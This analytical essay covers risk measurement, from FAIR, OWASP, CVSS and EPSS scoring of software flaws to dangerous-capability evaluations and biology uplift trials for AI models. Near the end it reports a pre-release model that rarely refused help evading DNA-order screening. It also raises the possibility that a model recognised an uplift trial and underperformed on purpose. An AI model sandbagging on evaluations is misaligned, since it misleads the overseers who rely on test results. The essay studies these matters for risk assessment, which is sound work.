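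In the opposite case, skilled and highly motivated attackers anywhere on the internet score 9 on all four of their factors. The weakness scores 1 on each of its factors because it is unknown, practically impossible to discover and exploitable only in theory, and the application actively detects attacks. The total is again 40, so the mean is the same. A successful attack is improbable in both cases, for opposite reasons, but the high scores offset the low ones in the average.

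OWASP lets testers give some factors more weight, which reduces this effect without removing it. Multiplying the scores would keep a very low score from being hidden by the others, but it would not produce a probability, because a 9 for motive is only a rating. To get a probability, the tester would need to estimate how many attacks to expect and what share would succeed.

OWASP now opens the page with a disclaimer that mentions years of debate over how to weight the attackers' skill and refers readers to more mature methods. The first of these is NIST's guide, which also allows a weighted average.

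OWASP had dealt with the problem more openly in its 2017 list of the ten main risks to web applications. OWASP's *Top 10 2017 Note About Risks* (2017) warns that the ratings leave out the likelihood of the threat agent, which could significantly affect the overall likelihood. Openly leaving attackers out is less misleading than averaging them in, because readers then know they still have to estimate the attackers' part.

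### From "vulnerability" to "susceptibility"

FAIR's definition worked in calculations but caused confusion in conversation. Most security staff use "vulnerability" to mean a flaw, as does the CVE Program, which keeps a public register of flaws in software and hardware. When a FAIR analyst said that a server's vulnerability was 1%, a colleague might reasonably have thought the analyst meant a particular flaw and asked which one.

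The Open Group updated its FAIR standards in late 2020. According to Linford in *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2*, the content did not change substantially. But the Open Group accepted "susceptibility" as a synonym for FAIR's "vulnerability". The FAIR Institute welcomed this as a way to avoid confusion with the flaws that security staff look for.

In January 2025, the FAIR Institute replaced "vulnerability" with "susceptibility" in version 3.0 of its *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), keeping the old definition word for word. Its *FAIR Standards Update* explains that different versions of the model had been using different terms. The Open Group kept "vulnerability" as its main term. It published a new version of its taxonomy in May 2025, but *Exciting Updates for the Open FAIR Body of Knowledge and Certification Program* (Linford and Brouch, 2025)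 describes the changes as limited and made mostly to match a revised NIST framework. Tucker, the FAIR Institute's managing director, calls the two models "materially identical" apart from the word.

The change is worthwhile because the old vocabulary used one word for both the cause and the effect, while an analyst can now say that a vulnerability raises a server's susceptibility from 1% to 5%. But "susceptibility" is also ambiguous, since ISO uses it in defining vulnerability without meaning a probability. A reader who sees "susceptibility: 90%" in a summary may still think that harm is 90% likely, unless the words "if someone attacks" appear beside it.

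### When attackers choose the weakest target

Multiplying the number of attacks by the share that succeed always gives the number of successful attacks, but it can mislead analysts who estimate the two factors separately, because one may depend on the other. The Open Group assumes that FAIR's factors are independent. This is reasonable for storms, which are no more frequent where roofs are weak. But burglars look for weak locks, so weaker locks can lead to more attempted burglaries.

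Louis Anthony Cox made this criticism of a similar formula, which US agencies used to decide how to protect infrastructure from terrorists. The formula multiplies threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that the attack succeeds) and consequence. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), Cox objected that the formula leaves out correlations among the three factors, that the resulting risks cannot simply be added together, and that it does not show how best to divide a defence budget.

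Suppose half the houses on a street have weak locks, which give way nine times out of ten, and half have strong locks, which give way one time in ten. Burglars make 100 tries a year. An assessor who multiplies 100 tries by the average susceptibility of 50% expects 50 break-ins. If the burglars recognise the weak locks and try only those, there will be 90. On a neighbouring street, every lock gives way six times out of ten, so 100 tries lead to 60 break-ins. The assessor would rank the neighbouring street as more dangerous, although it is safer. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, point out more generally that correlations can reverse the formula's rankings.

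The assessor can correct this error by using conditional probabilities more carefully. One way is to estimate the number of tries and the susceptibility for each kind of lock, multiply the two, and add the results. All 100 tries are at weak locks and 90% of them succeed, which gives 90 break-ins. Another way is to use the susceptibility of the houses that burglars actually try, which is 90%, instead of the average for the street.

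A change in the defences is harder to deal with. Each weak house in the street gets two tries and 1.8 break-ins a year. If one owner fits a strong lock and the assessor still assumes two tries, the estimate for that house falls to 0.2 break-ins. But the burglars leave that house alone and share their 100 tries among the other 49 weak houses. The house then has no break-ins, but the street still has 90, so a council that paid for the lock to reduce burglary would gain nothing.

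This is an example of threat shifting. NIST warns that more sophisticated attackers tend to take the path of least resistance and that their responses are not always predictable. It lets assessors explain how they allowed for threat shifting and deterrence, but gives no method for calculating the effect. FAIR can account for it in the probability of action, which depends on how much effort an attack seems to need, but the analyst has to remember to change that factor as well as the resistance strength. The safest approach is to re-estimate both the number of attacks and the susceptibility for each defence under consideration.

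Timing can cause the same kind of error. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who waits until the chance of success is high enough. Suppose a museum's guards are alert on most nights, when a thief has a 10% chance of success, but careless on a few, when the chance is 80%. A tester who tries on random nights will measure a susceptibility not far above 10%. A thief who watches the guards will try only on the careless nights, so the relevant susceptibility is 80%. The condition "given that it occurs" does not distinguish these cases, because it omits the attacker's reason for acting.

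### What the defender does not know

Attackers may also learn things the defender cannot. Brown and Cox describe two possible attacks, perhaps on two port cities. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can concentrate on one target, cutting the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both less well, cutting the deaths at either to 200,000. The attacker can carry out only one attack.

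On these figures the attacker should choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. If it will, which has a 60% chance, he carries it out. Otherwise he switches to A, which still has a 30% chance of working. Concentrating on B now saves 540,000 lives on average (60% of 900,000). Protecting both saves 480,000 from B and 96,000 from A, or 576,000 in total. The defender's original probabilities were correct but led to the wrong decision because they left out what the attacker could learn before choosing.

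An attacker may even use the defender's own estimates, and by doing so make them wrong. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, the defender's experts rank five attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because he considers them too hard, so he carries out the third.

Brown and Cox were criticising a 2010 article by Ezell and colleagues, who held that all probabilities depend on what the assessor currently knows, whether the subject is terrorism or natural disasters. They regarded expected consequences as a useful first indicator of risk. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have.

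Brown and Cox are right that the formula can mislead even well-informed experts, and a single counterexample is enough to prove it. But their examples are invented, so they do not show how often the formula leads to bad decisions in practice. Simple multiplication may be quite accurate when attackers have little chance to study their targets, as with criminals who send the same email to thousands of companies. In the port example, concentrating on B is still the right choice if research would only slightly change the attacker's estimates.

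Cox recommends a different calculation for attackers who plan. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each defence, then chooses the defence with the best result after that response. This requires some knowledge of what the attacker wants and can do. If the defender does not know what the attacker may have learned, Brown and Cox suggest listing the attack probabilities consistent with the evidence and choosing the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. That defence works reasonably well across the list, and choosing it does not require a single figure for the likelihood of attack.

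Conditional probabilities are still the right way to express the result of a test, whether of a lock or, when an analyst applies FAIR to AI misuse, of a model's safeguards. An assessor can use them to avoid rating harm as more likely than the attack that causes it, and to account for attackers' known preferences. The assessor still needs a separate estimate of the number of attacks. If a tester finds that 10% of attempts succeed, the expected harm is one incident every ten years at one attempt a year, and a hundred incidents a year at a thousand attempts a year.

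## Severity scores and exploitation forecasts for software flaws

For most kinds of attack, nobody has enough records to estimate the number of attempts. Attacks on published software flaws are an exception. The CVE Program gives each flaw a public identifier, most flaws receive a severity score, and security companies record which ones attackers try to use. Researchers can therefore measure how well severity scores predict attacks, and the scores predict them poorly, though better than chance.

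### What a CVSS score measures

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of computer security response teams, maintains it. Most people see only the base score, which combines how easy the flaw is to exploit with how much damage an attacker could do. Ease depends partly on whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and whether the attack needs an account or a user's help. Damage is the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", and scores of 9.0 or more are "critical".

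If locks had CVSS base scores, each score would describe a model of lock and the worst a burglar could do after opening it. Every house with that lock would get the same score, whether or not burglars ever came to the street. Besides how bad the result would be, CVSS "severity" includes ease of exploitation, as NIST's severity scale does.

FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) says that base scores measure severity and warns against using them alone to assess risk. FIRST's earlier *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* already had a section headed "CVSS Measures Severity, not Risk". NIST, which publishes CVSS scores in its National Vulnerability Database, states on its *Vulnerability Metrics* page that CVSS "is not a measure of risk".

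Security teams widely use CVSS severity scores to decide what to fix first, and the payment card industry and parts of the US government require them, according to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*. Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching, more precision* says CVSS has been the default for over a decade. It contrasts a flaw that scores 9.8 but that nobody will ever exploit with one that scores 7.2 and that attackers are already exploiting. A team that fixes flaws in order of score would wrongly leave the second until after the first.

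FIRST's remedy is to let users add "threat" metrics, which reflect what attackers are doing, and "environmental" metrics, which reflect how an organisation uses the software. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes this as moving from worst-case severity towards an estimate of risk. But *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) points out that NIST distributes only the base metrics at scale. Each organisation has to supply the rest itself for each flaw, which may be why many stop at the base score.

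### Forecasting attempts

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), developed by a FIRST working group, gives the probability that someone will be seen trying to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The first version covered the year after a flaw's publication, which members of the group found impractical because most of their decisions concerned the next round of patching.

Jacobs and colleagues describe the third version. Four organisations supplied records of attempted exploitation from intrusion detection systems and honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attackers. The model learned which of 1,477 characteristics go with such attempts. These characteristics include the flaw's age, its vendor, its CVSS metrics, mentions on Twitter and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. The model gives every published flaw a number between 0 and 1, which is updated daily.

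An attempt counts even if it fails or the target does not have the flaw. EPSS therefore forecasts threat events across the whole world, not harm. Suppose a laptop has ten flaws, each with an EPSS score of 5%. If the flaws are independent, the chance that a sensor somewhere records an attempt to exploit at least one of them is about 40%. Jacobs and colleagues suggest this kind of calculation for a single device, but the chance that anyone attacks this laptop may be far smaller.

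EPSS also leaves out how much damage an attack would do, as Koscinski and colleagues note in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025). When GitHub (2024) added EPSS scores to its database of flaws, it told users that "higher scores mean higher risk". This mistakes likelihood for risk, just as people mistake CVSS severity scores for measures of risk.

Jacobs and colleagues tested the forecasts on December 2022 and found them well calibrated. Among flaws given a particular probability, roughly that share saw an exploitation attempt. The average squared gap between forecast and outcome (the Brier score) was 0.0162, where 0 is perfect. Attackers tried only about 4% of flaws that month, which makes a low score easier to get. Giving every flaw a 4% chance would have scored about 0.04, so the forecasts were still a clear improvement.

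Version 4 followed in March 2025. *Introducing EPSS v4*, from Empirical Security, the company that now supports the model, reports that version 3 had become slightly less accurate over two years. Version 5, the latest, was released on 15 June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives version 5 a result of 0.633 on a test of how well it ranks exploited flaws above the others, compared with 0.514 for version 4. Random guessing would get about 0.025, and a perfect ranking would get 1.

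### How many flaws attackers use

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. A listed flaw must also have a CVE identifier and an available remedy, and be relevant to systems used by the US government or critical infrastructure. Federal agencies must fix listed flaws, usually within two weeks.

CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws is reliable about what it includes, but it leaves out many. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, combined it with a commercial list and found that CISA had listed 72% of the exploited flaws in the products of a group of large US firms, but only 6% of those in Chinese firms' products.

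To estimate what such lists miss, Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a NIST white paper, proposed a metric that looks backwards. It uses a flaw's old EPSS scores to estimate the probability that someone has already observed its exploitation:

**LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)**

Each *p* is the EPSS score at the start of a 30-day period. If the last period is shorter, its score is reduced in proportion. A flaw that scores 5% in twelve successive periods has a LEV of 46%. In one of Mell and Spring's examples, a flaw in a WordPress plugin never had an EPSS score above 16%, but its LEV reached 70% after twenty periods. They suggest that defenders rank each flaw by its EPSS score or its LEV, whichever is higher, and give 100% to any flaw on a list of those known to have been exploited.

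Mell and Spring present the result as a lower bound, because EPSS does not raise a flaw's score after sensors record its exploitation. But the formula treats each period as independent, and attackers tend to return to the same flaws. Jacobs and colleagues counted 12,243 flaws with attempted exploitation between July 2016 and December 2022, almost 8,000 of them in the final month alone. If attackers use the same 5% of a group of flaws every month, the share exploited over a year is 5%, but the formula gives 46%. The metric could therefore be much too high. Mell and Spring acknowledge that its margin of error is unknown and list dependence between scores among the possible faults.

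The available figures count different things:

| What the source counted | Share of flaws | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high or critical, December 2022 | 58.1% of all published | Jacobs and colleagues |
| Rated high or critical, March 2025 | 50.7% of those with a CVSS score | Empirical Security |
| Attempts recorded by sensors, July 2016 to December 2022 | 6.4% of all published | Jacobs and colleagues |
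| Publicly reported exploitation by 28 October 2026 | 1.4% to 2.4%, depending on the group of vendors, of those published from January 2024 to March 2026 | Mosk |
| Past exploitation estimated from EPSS scores, January 2025 | 1.5% of those published since March 2023, 14.6% of all | Mell and Spring |
| In CISA's catalogue, December 2024 | 0.5% of all published | Mell and Spring |

Part of the gap between 6.4% and Mosk's figures is probably because sensors record failed attempts, which the catalogues mostly leave out. Newer flaws have also had less time to attract attackers. By every direct count, flaws rated high or critical outnumber exploited ones by at least nine to one. According to Empirical Security, more than half of flaws were still rated high or critical in June 2026.

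### Patching by severity and by forecast

Companies fix only about 15.5% of their open flaws in a month, so if a rule selects more than half of them, companies must still decide which to fix first. Jacobs and colleagues compared the effort and coverage of several rules on the flaws published by 1 December 2022. Effort is the share of all flaws that a rule selects, and coverage is the share of flaws exploited in the next 30 days that the rule would have selected.

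| Rule | Effort | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or higher | 58.1% | 82.1% |
| EPSS 8.8% or higher | 7.3% | 82% |
| CVSS 9.1 or higher | about 15% | 33.5% |
| EPSS, same effort | about 15% | 90.4% |
| In CISA's catalogue | 0.5% | 5.9% |

A team that followed EPSS would have achieved the same coverage by fixing just under 14,000 flaws instead of 110,000. The comparison somewhat favours EPSS, because its developers did the comparison and judged both systems by the kind of sensor data they had used to train the model.

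Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, ran a more independent test. They took flaws published from mid-March to December 2025, reconstructed the scores each had 30 days after publication, and selected the top 5% under each system. Of the 40 flaws that CISA added to its catalogue in the following 180 days, 16 were in the top 5% for EPSS and 5 for CVSS, while a random selection would have included about 2. Among flaws published in the first three months of 2026, however, the top 5% for CVSS included 4 of the 11 added to the catalogue, and the top 5% for EPSS included 3.

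The result for early 2026 depends partly on how ties are broken. CVSS has only 101 possible scores, and many flaws share a score of 9.8. The CVSS list for that period had room for 589 of the 1,434 flaws tied at 9.8, and Martinuz and Ceravolo filled the places by date of publication. Other choices could have given CVSS anywhere from 1 to 5 catches. For 2025, no choice among the tied flaws could have raised CVSS above 9 catches, so EPSS would have led however the ties were broken. In both periods, more than half of the flaws that CISA later listed were on neither system's list.

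### Is CVSS a bad measure of risk, or no measure?

The same figures partly support CVSS. A random 15% of flaws should include about 15% of the exploited ones, but the same share chosen by CVSS score includes 33.5%. Attackers presumably prefer flaws that are easy to exploit and give them control of a system, and those qualities raise a flaw's CVSS score. EPSS also uses CVSS metrics as inputs. Risk includes the size of the harm, which a severity score covers and EPSS omits. On this view, CVSS is a noisy measure of risk, and FIRST's description of it as "not risk" is too strong.

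But CVSS scores are considerably noisy. One provider scored a flaw in Martinuz and Ceravolo's data at 9.9 and NIST scored it at 8.8, a difference large enough to drop it from the CVSS list between the seventh and thirtieth days after publication. Over the same period its EPSS score rose from 3.5% to 63.8%, and CISA later listed it. A noisy measure is a weak basis for a mandatory rule when a better measure is free. CVSS makes more sense as an estimate of what an attack could do, used alongside a separate estimate of whether anyone will attack.

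CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, published a critique of EPSS by a member of its working group, who complained that even members could not see how the model was built or formally oversee it. The member also warned that a few donors supplied the data and could stop providing it, or start charging for it, at any time. According to Koscinski and colleagues, FIRST has published the general method but not the data or the code. Outsiders can check the forecasts against later events, as Martinuz and Ceravolo did, but they can't find out why a particular flaw got its score.

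The sensors also miss some attacks. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that the sensors mostly monitor internet-facing systems, detect only attacks for which someone has written a signature, and are less suited to industrial and medical equipment. They would probably not detect an infected memory stick carried to a laboratory instrument. A low score for a flaw exploited this way may therefore reflect missing data rather than a low likelihood of exploitation.

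These are good reasons not to rely on EPSS alone. CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* now takes roughly that position, describing EPSS as a potentially valuable input to CERT/CC's own method for deciding which flaws to fix. Mell and Spring quote FIRST's advice that evidence of current exploitation should override the EPSS score.

### What AI has changed so far

AI tools have made flaws much easier to find. SecurityBrief reported that FIRST raised its forecast for 2026 to 66,000 published flaws and attributed part of the rise to AI. Mosk provides the most direct evidence on whether attackers are also exploiting more flaws.

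In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. Attackers did not have the model. Mosk compared these firms with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude, and with 26 other large firms. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, and the share of their flaws exploited within a month of publication fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

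The share fell because the firms disclosed more flaws in total, not because attackers exploited fewer. Both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of each month's disclosed flaws within three months. Mosk cautions that these numbers are large enough to rule out a doubling of attacks but too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction. His counts also miss any exploitation that began more than three months after a flaw's publication.

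Mosk could not tell whether attackers now move faster after a flaw becomes public. Only five of the firms' flaws from the months after launch were first exploited in the 90 days after disclosure, which is too few to estimate a change.

EPSS rated the firms' new flaws about as likely to attract attackers as their earlier ones. The expected number of exploited flaws therefore rose with the number of disclosures, but the observed number did not. The comparison is loose, because EPSS predicts attempts while Mosk counted reported exploitation. Still, it suggests that EPSS overestimates how likely attackers are to exploit flaws that AI finds. A flaw found through a systematic search of the code may get the same score as other flaws even if attackers have no interest in it.

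Published exploit code may be becoming a less useful warning sign for a similar reason. Compared with the 26 other large firms, the US firms' number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, while their number of exploited flaws stayed level. In *FORGE* (2026), AI agents trying to exploit known flaws succeeded about equally often at every EPSS score level, for about $1.50 per flaw. This finding about capability does not show that attackers will use all those flaws, but it does suggest that difficulty and cost no longer protect the low-scoring ones.

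If attackers get equally good tools, the error could reverse. EPSS was trained on the activity of attackers who had limited time and chose their targets accordingly, and flaws that were not worth their effort may be worth spending $1.50 on. The third version was trained on a single year of data, so its scores would take time to reflect a sudden change in attackers' habits. Until they did, defenders would see low probabilities for flaws that had become attractive.

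EPSS's developers can at least find out when this happens, because they record exploitation of about 12,000 flaws a month. They can compare each forecast with the outcome 30 days later and retrain the model. Nobody has a comparable record for catastrophes caused by AI.

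## What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

Because there is no record of AI catastrophes to learn from, developers test what their models could help someone do. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers might have a model troubleshoot a virology experiment or break into a simulated network, usually with its refusals switched off and the best available tools attached. The result indicates how much help an attacker could get from the model, which is only part of what determines the likelihood of an attack.

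### Misuse in FAIR's terms

Jack Jones designed FAIR for company losses, but its factors also fit the misuse of AI. Suppose the feared event is that a small group makes and releases a biological weapon with a model's help:

| Factor | In this scenario | Where evidence could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Threat event frequency | How many groups try in a year | Police and intelligence records, suspicious use of the model |
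| Threat capability | The group's own skill and resources, plus the model's help | Capability evaluations, for the model's part only |
| Resistance strength | The model's safeguards, suppliers' checks on customers, policing | Attack tests, for the safeguards only |
| Susceptibility | The chance that an attempt succeeds | A calculation from capability and resistance |
| Severity | Deaths, illness and economic damage | Past outbreaks and models of how disease spreads |

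A capability evaluation measures one input to threat capability. It does not measure a vulnerability of the model, because a model that can explain a laboratory technique is working as its developer intended. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses such as a safeguard that a clever prompt can bypass or a supplier's failure to check its customers.

Testers can hold the capability fixed while the safeguards change. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several versions of one OpenAI model that differed only in their safeguards. With the external filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI repaired the weakness in the model's own refusals and supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with the public product's full safeguards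 had refused these requests throughout SecureBio's tests.

A hypothetical example shows how capability affects likelihood. Suppose two groups a year attempt an attack and each has a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. A new model then doubles the chance of success to 2%, and a third group decides to try because the model could help. The expected number is now 0.06 a year, or about one every 17 years. The likelihood has tripled, although the model only doubled each group's chance of success.

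The model raised the likelihood both by improving the odds of success, which alone would have given 0.04 successes a year, and by adding an attempt, which alone would have given 0.03. A capability evaluation provides evidence about the odds. The number of attempts depends on people's motives and beliefs, and testers learn almost nothing about these from the model.

A doubling does not determine the result either. If the third group consists of beginners who have only a 0.5% chance even with help, the total is 0.045. If safeguards block nine in ten attempts to get the model's help, most groups fall back on their original 1% chance, and the total for three attempts a year is 0.033. If the safeguards also discourage the third group from trying, the total is 0.022, barely above the starting point. An analyst may count the safeguards as resistance or as a limit on the attackers' capability, but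 not as both.

### A trial in a real laboratory

An uplift study compares people who have a model with people who do not, so it comes closer to an attacker's situation than a test of the model alone. In AI safety research, "uplift" means an increase in what people can do as a result of access to AI, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). The guidelines avoid the colloquial label for such studies as a main term because it does not specify a study's design, what the study estimates or the direction of the effect.

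*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of hands-on laboratory work. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, turned off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that researchers commonly use to carry genes into cells. Participants received no protocols or technical instruction, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones.

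The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference is far too small to show whether the models helped. The data are consistent with the models having cut the success rate to a quarter, multiplied it by 2.6, or had any effect in between.

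Other measures suggest that models helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with models finished about six days sooner. That group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Models helped less with assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source.

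After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI help could also have no effect or make success less likely.

This trial does not rule out that models give novices uplift. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial of this size would miss the effect assumed in the worked example about two times in three.

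Modest help with each step of an attack could also compound. If an attack has five independent steps and a group has a 40% chance of succeeding at each, its chance of completing all five is about 1%. A model that makes each step 1.42 times as likely to succeed raises that to about 6%. The trial results show no sign of such compounding. In the combined model, help made the three-task sequence an estimated 1.32 times as likely to succeed, whereas compounding would have made it about 2.9 times as likely. Help that is good for one step and poor for the next does not compound at a steady rate, though the estimates are too uncertain to rule compounding out.

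The trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants did not obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, and some tasks were simpler than the real ones. The models tested are now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case for newer models.

The trial also cannot measure how often people would attempt an attack. All 153 people worked on the tasks because the researchers paid them by the hour. In FAIR's terms, the researchers set the number of attempts and removed much of the resistance, since the classifiers were off and nobody was trying to catch the participants. These choices are reasonable for measuring skill, but they mean that 5.2% is neither the chance of an attack nor the chance that a real attempt succeeds.

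### Larger effects on a screen

Models of the same generation had a far larger effect in a study of computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also taken four of the tests without AI, and novices with models beat them on three.

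Models working alone often did even better than the novices using them. The novices apparently did not get the models' best answers, perhaps because they could not tell good answers from bad ones.

Benchmark scores are further from an attack because they involve no attacker. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that leading models score about 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems, while expert virologists score about 22%. But the virologists also know how to handle cells, notice when a culture looks wrong and decide what to ask, so the scores don't show that anyone with a model is now more dangerous than a virologist. Experts also wrote the questions in their own vocabulary, so a score measures what the model can contribute when someone describes the problem well.

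The three kinds of test give very different impressions of similar models:

| Test | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology benchmark | Model alone with experts | About 52% against 22% |
| Computer-based tasks | Novices with and without models | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Laboratory sequence | Novices with and without models | 5.2% against 6.6% completed it |

No single conversion factor links these results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different studies. It recommends separate measurements for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure, and separate results for different types of user. A lone actor may gain information but still lack practical skill, while an organised group can divide the work. An insider who already has access can bypass many of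 the checks. A state may gain little relative to its existing capability, but that gain could matter more in absolute terms.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a growing number of people have enough rare knowledge to attempt misuse. Their results support this, at least for knowledge that someone can apply at a computer. But we can't infer from this how many of those people will try. If a million more people could attempt an attack and one in a hundred million wants to, the expected number of new attackers is 0.01.

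### From "risk levels" to capability thresholds

OpenAI used to present the results of capability evaluations as levels of risk. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) proposed a scorecard that would rate each danger "low", "medium", "high" or "critical", before and after safeguards. A model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk was "medium" if the model meaningfully helped experts create a known threat, and "high" if it helped anyone with basic training to do so or helped an expert develop a new kind of threat.

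These describe what a model can do for people who try. To find the risk after safeguards, OpenAI planned to rerun the evaluations on the protected model, which would measure how much of the capability people could still use. The results would still not include how many people were trying. The sample scorecard came close to including that number in its persuasion entry, which left a blank for the percentage of users using the model for political persuasion.

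OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was rated "medium" or lower, and would develop it further only if that risk was rated "high" or lower. On the scorecard, "low risk" meant that the model was of little use to an attacker, but a reader could reasonably have taken it to mean that harm was unlikely.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists capability and risk in separate columns. The "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is now a level of capability. A model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered, and this help enables them to create known threats. The next column gives the risk, a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks with biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which it had not been using to make decisions.

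The new threshold is close to the old definition of "high" risk, so what changed is mostly the label. The change is still an improvement, because readers who see capability and likelihood presented separately can ask how they are connected. OpenAI does not say how many novices it expects to try, or how often they would fail because they lacked materials. It does promise to evaluate how likely severe harm is in actual use, given its safeguards, and to include the remaining risk in an internal safeguards report.

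The old reading persists outside OpenAI. In December 2025, *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg notice (Coulton, 2025), reported that the company was assuming new models could pose a "high" risk, although the framework's term is High capability.

The 2025 version still appears to be in force. In May, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach in a separate document on compliance with new laws, and in August it promised to develop the 2025 version further. Google DeepMind uses similar thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. Anthropic also uses capability thresholds, but its threshold for biological and chemical weapons is the starting point for the argument about likelihood that it recommends to developers.

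### Does a capability threshold need a likelihood?

There is a good practical case for basing decisions on capability. It rests on three premises, each partly true: a model that cannot help with an attack adds no risk of that kind; attempts are hard to observe, so estimates of likelihood are unreliable; and developers can test capability before release, while there is still time to act. On this argument, developers should test capability and add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold.

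If a model leaves attackers' chance of success unchanged at 1%, it adds no risk through better odds, whether they make two attempts a year or two thousand. The argument that a model is unable to help attackers therefore appeals to developers, because they can make it without knowing anything about attackers. OpenAI relied on this argument until 2025, when it explained that its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy.

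A useless model could still add risk by encouraging more attempts, if people believed it would help. In the worked example, three attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, give 0.03 expected successes a year instead of 0.02. Beliefs did diverge from experience in the laboratory trial, where participants without models became more convinced over the weeks that models would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that they had. The added risk is probably small for catastrophic attacks, which require more than optimism.

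A more serious difficulty is proving that a model cannot help. Testers may fail to find the right prompt or tool, and OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. Users can also combine several models, as Zhang and colleagues allowed their participants to do. Models also increasingly recognise tests. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* raises the possibility that a model's score dipped in an uplift trial because the model recognised the trial and underperformed, not because it was less capable.

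In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to certifying a model as safe, arguing that whether an output is harmful depends on who uses it and how. A model that writes a persuasive email usually lacks the context to distinguish marketing from phishing, because the harmful part may be a link that the sender adds later. They therefore think many defences belong outside the model, such as in email filters.

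Their argument is convincing for capable models, because two models with the same test score can carry very different risks if one is open to everyone and the other only to vetted hospitals. The argument is weaker against a claim of inability, because if a model cannot help in any setting, it makes no difference where the model is deployed. But that claim has to cover tools and software that users may attach after release, so it is still partly a claim about the model's surroundings.

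The premise that attempts are hard to observe mostly holds for biological attacks, which are rare and secret. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because defenders record large numbers of attempts. Developers can also see some attempts to misuse their own products. OpenAI lists monitoring use as a possible safeguard, along with restricting access to people it trusts, which reduces the number of likely attackers. But monitoring counts requests, and a request may come from a student, a novelist or a tester rather than an attacker. If people can download the model, the developer can't see the requests they make to their own copies.

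Anyone who chooses a threshold because the risk below it seems acceptable has implicitly guessed how many attacks will be attempted, even if the threshold doesn't mention attempts. Suppose a government would tolerate 0.03 successful attacks a year, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success without a model's help. With one attempt a year, a model could triple that chance without exceeding the limit. With two attempts, it could raise the chance by only half, and with three, it could not raise it at all.

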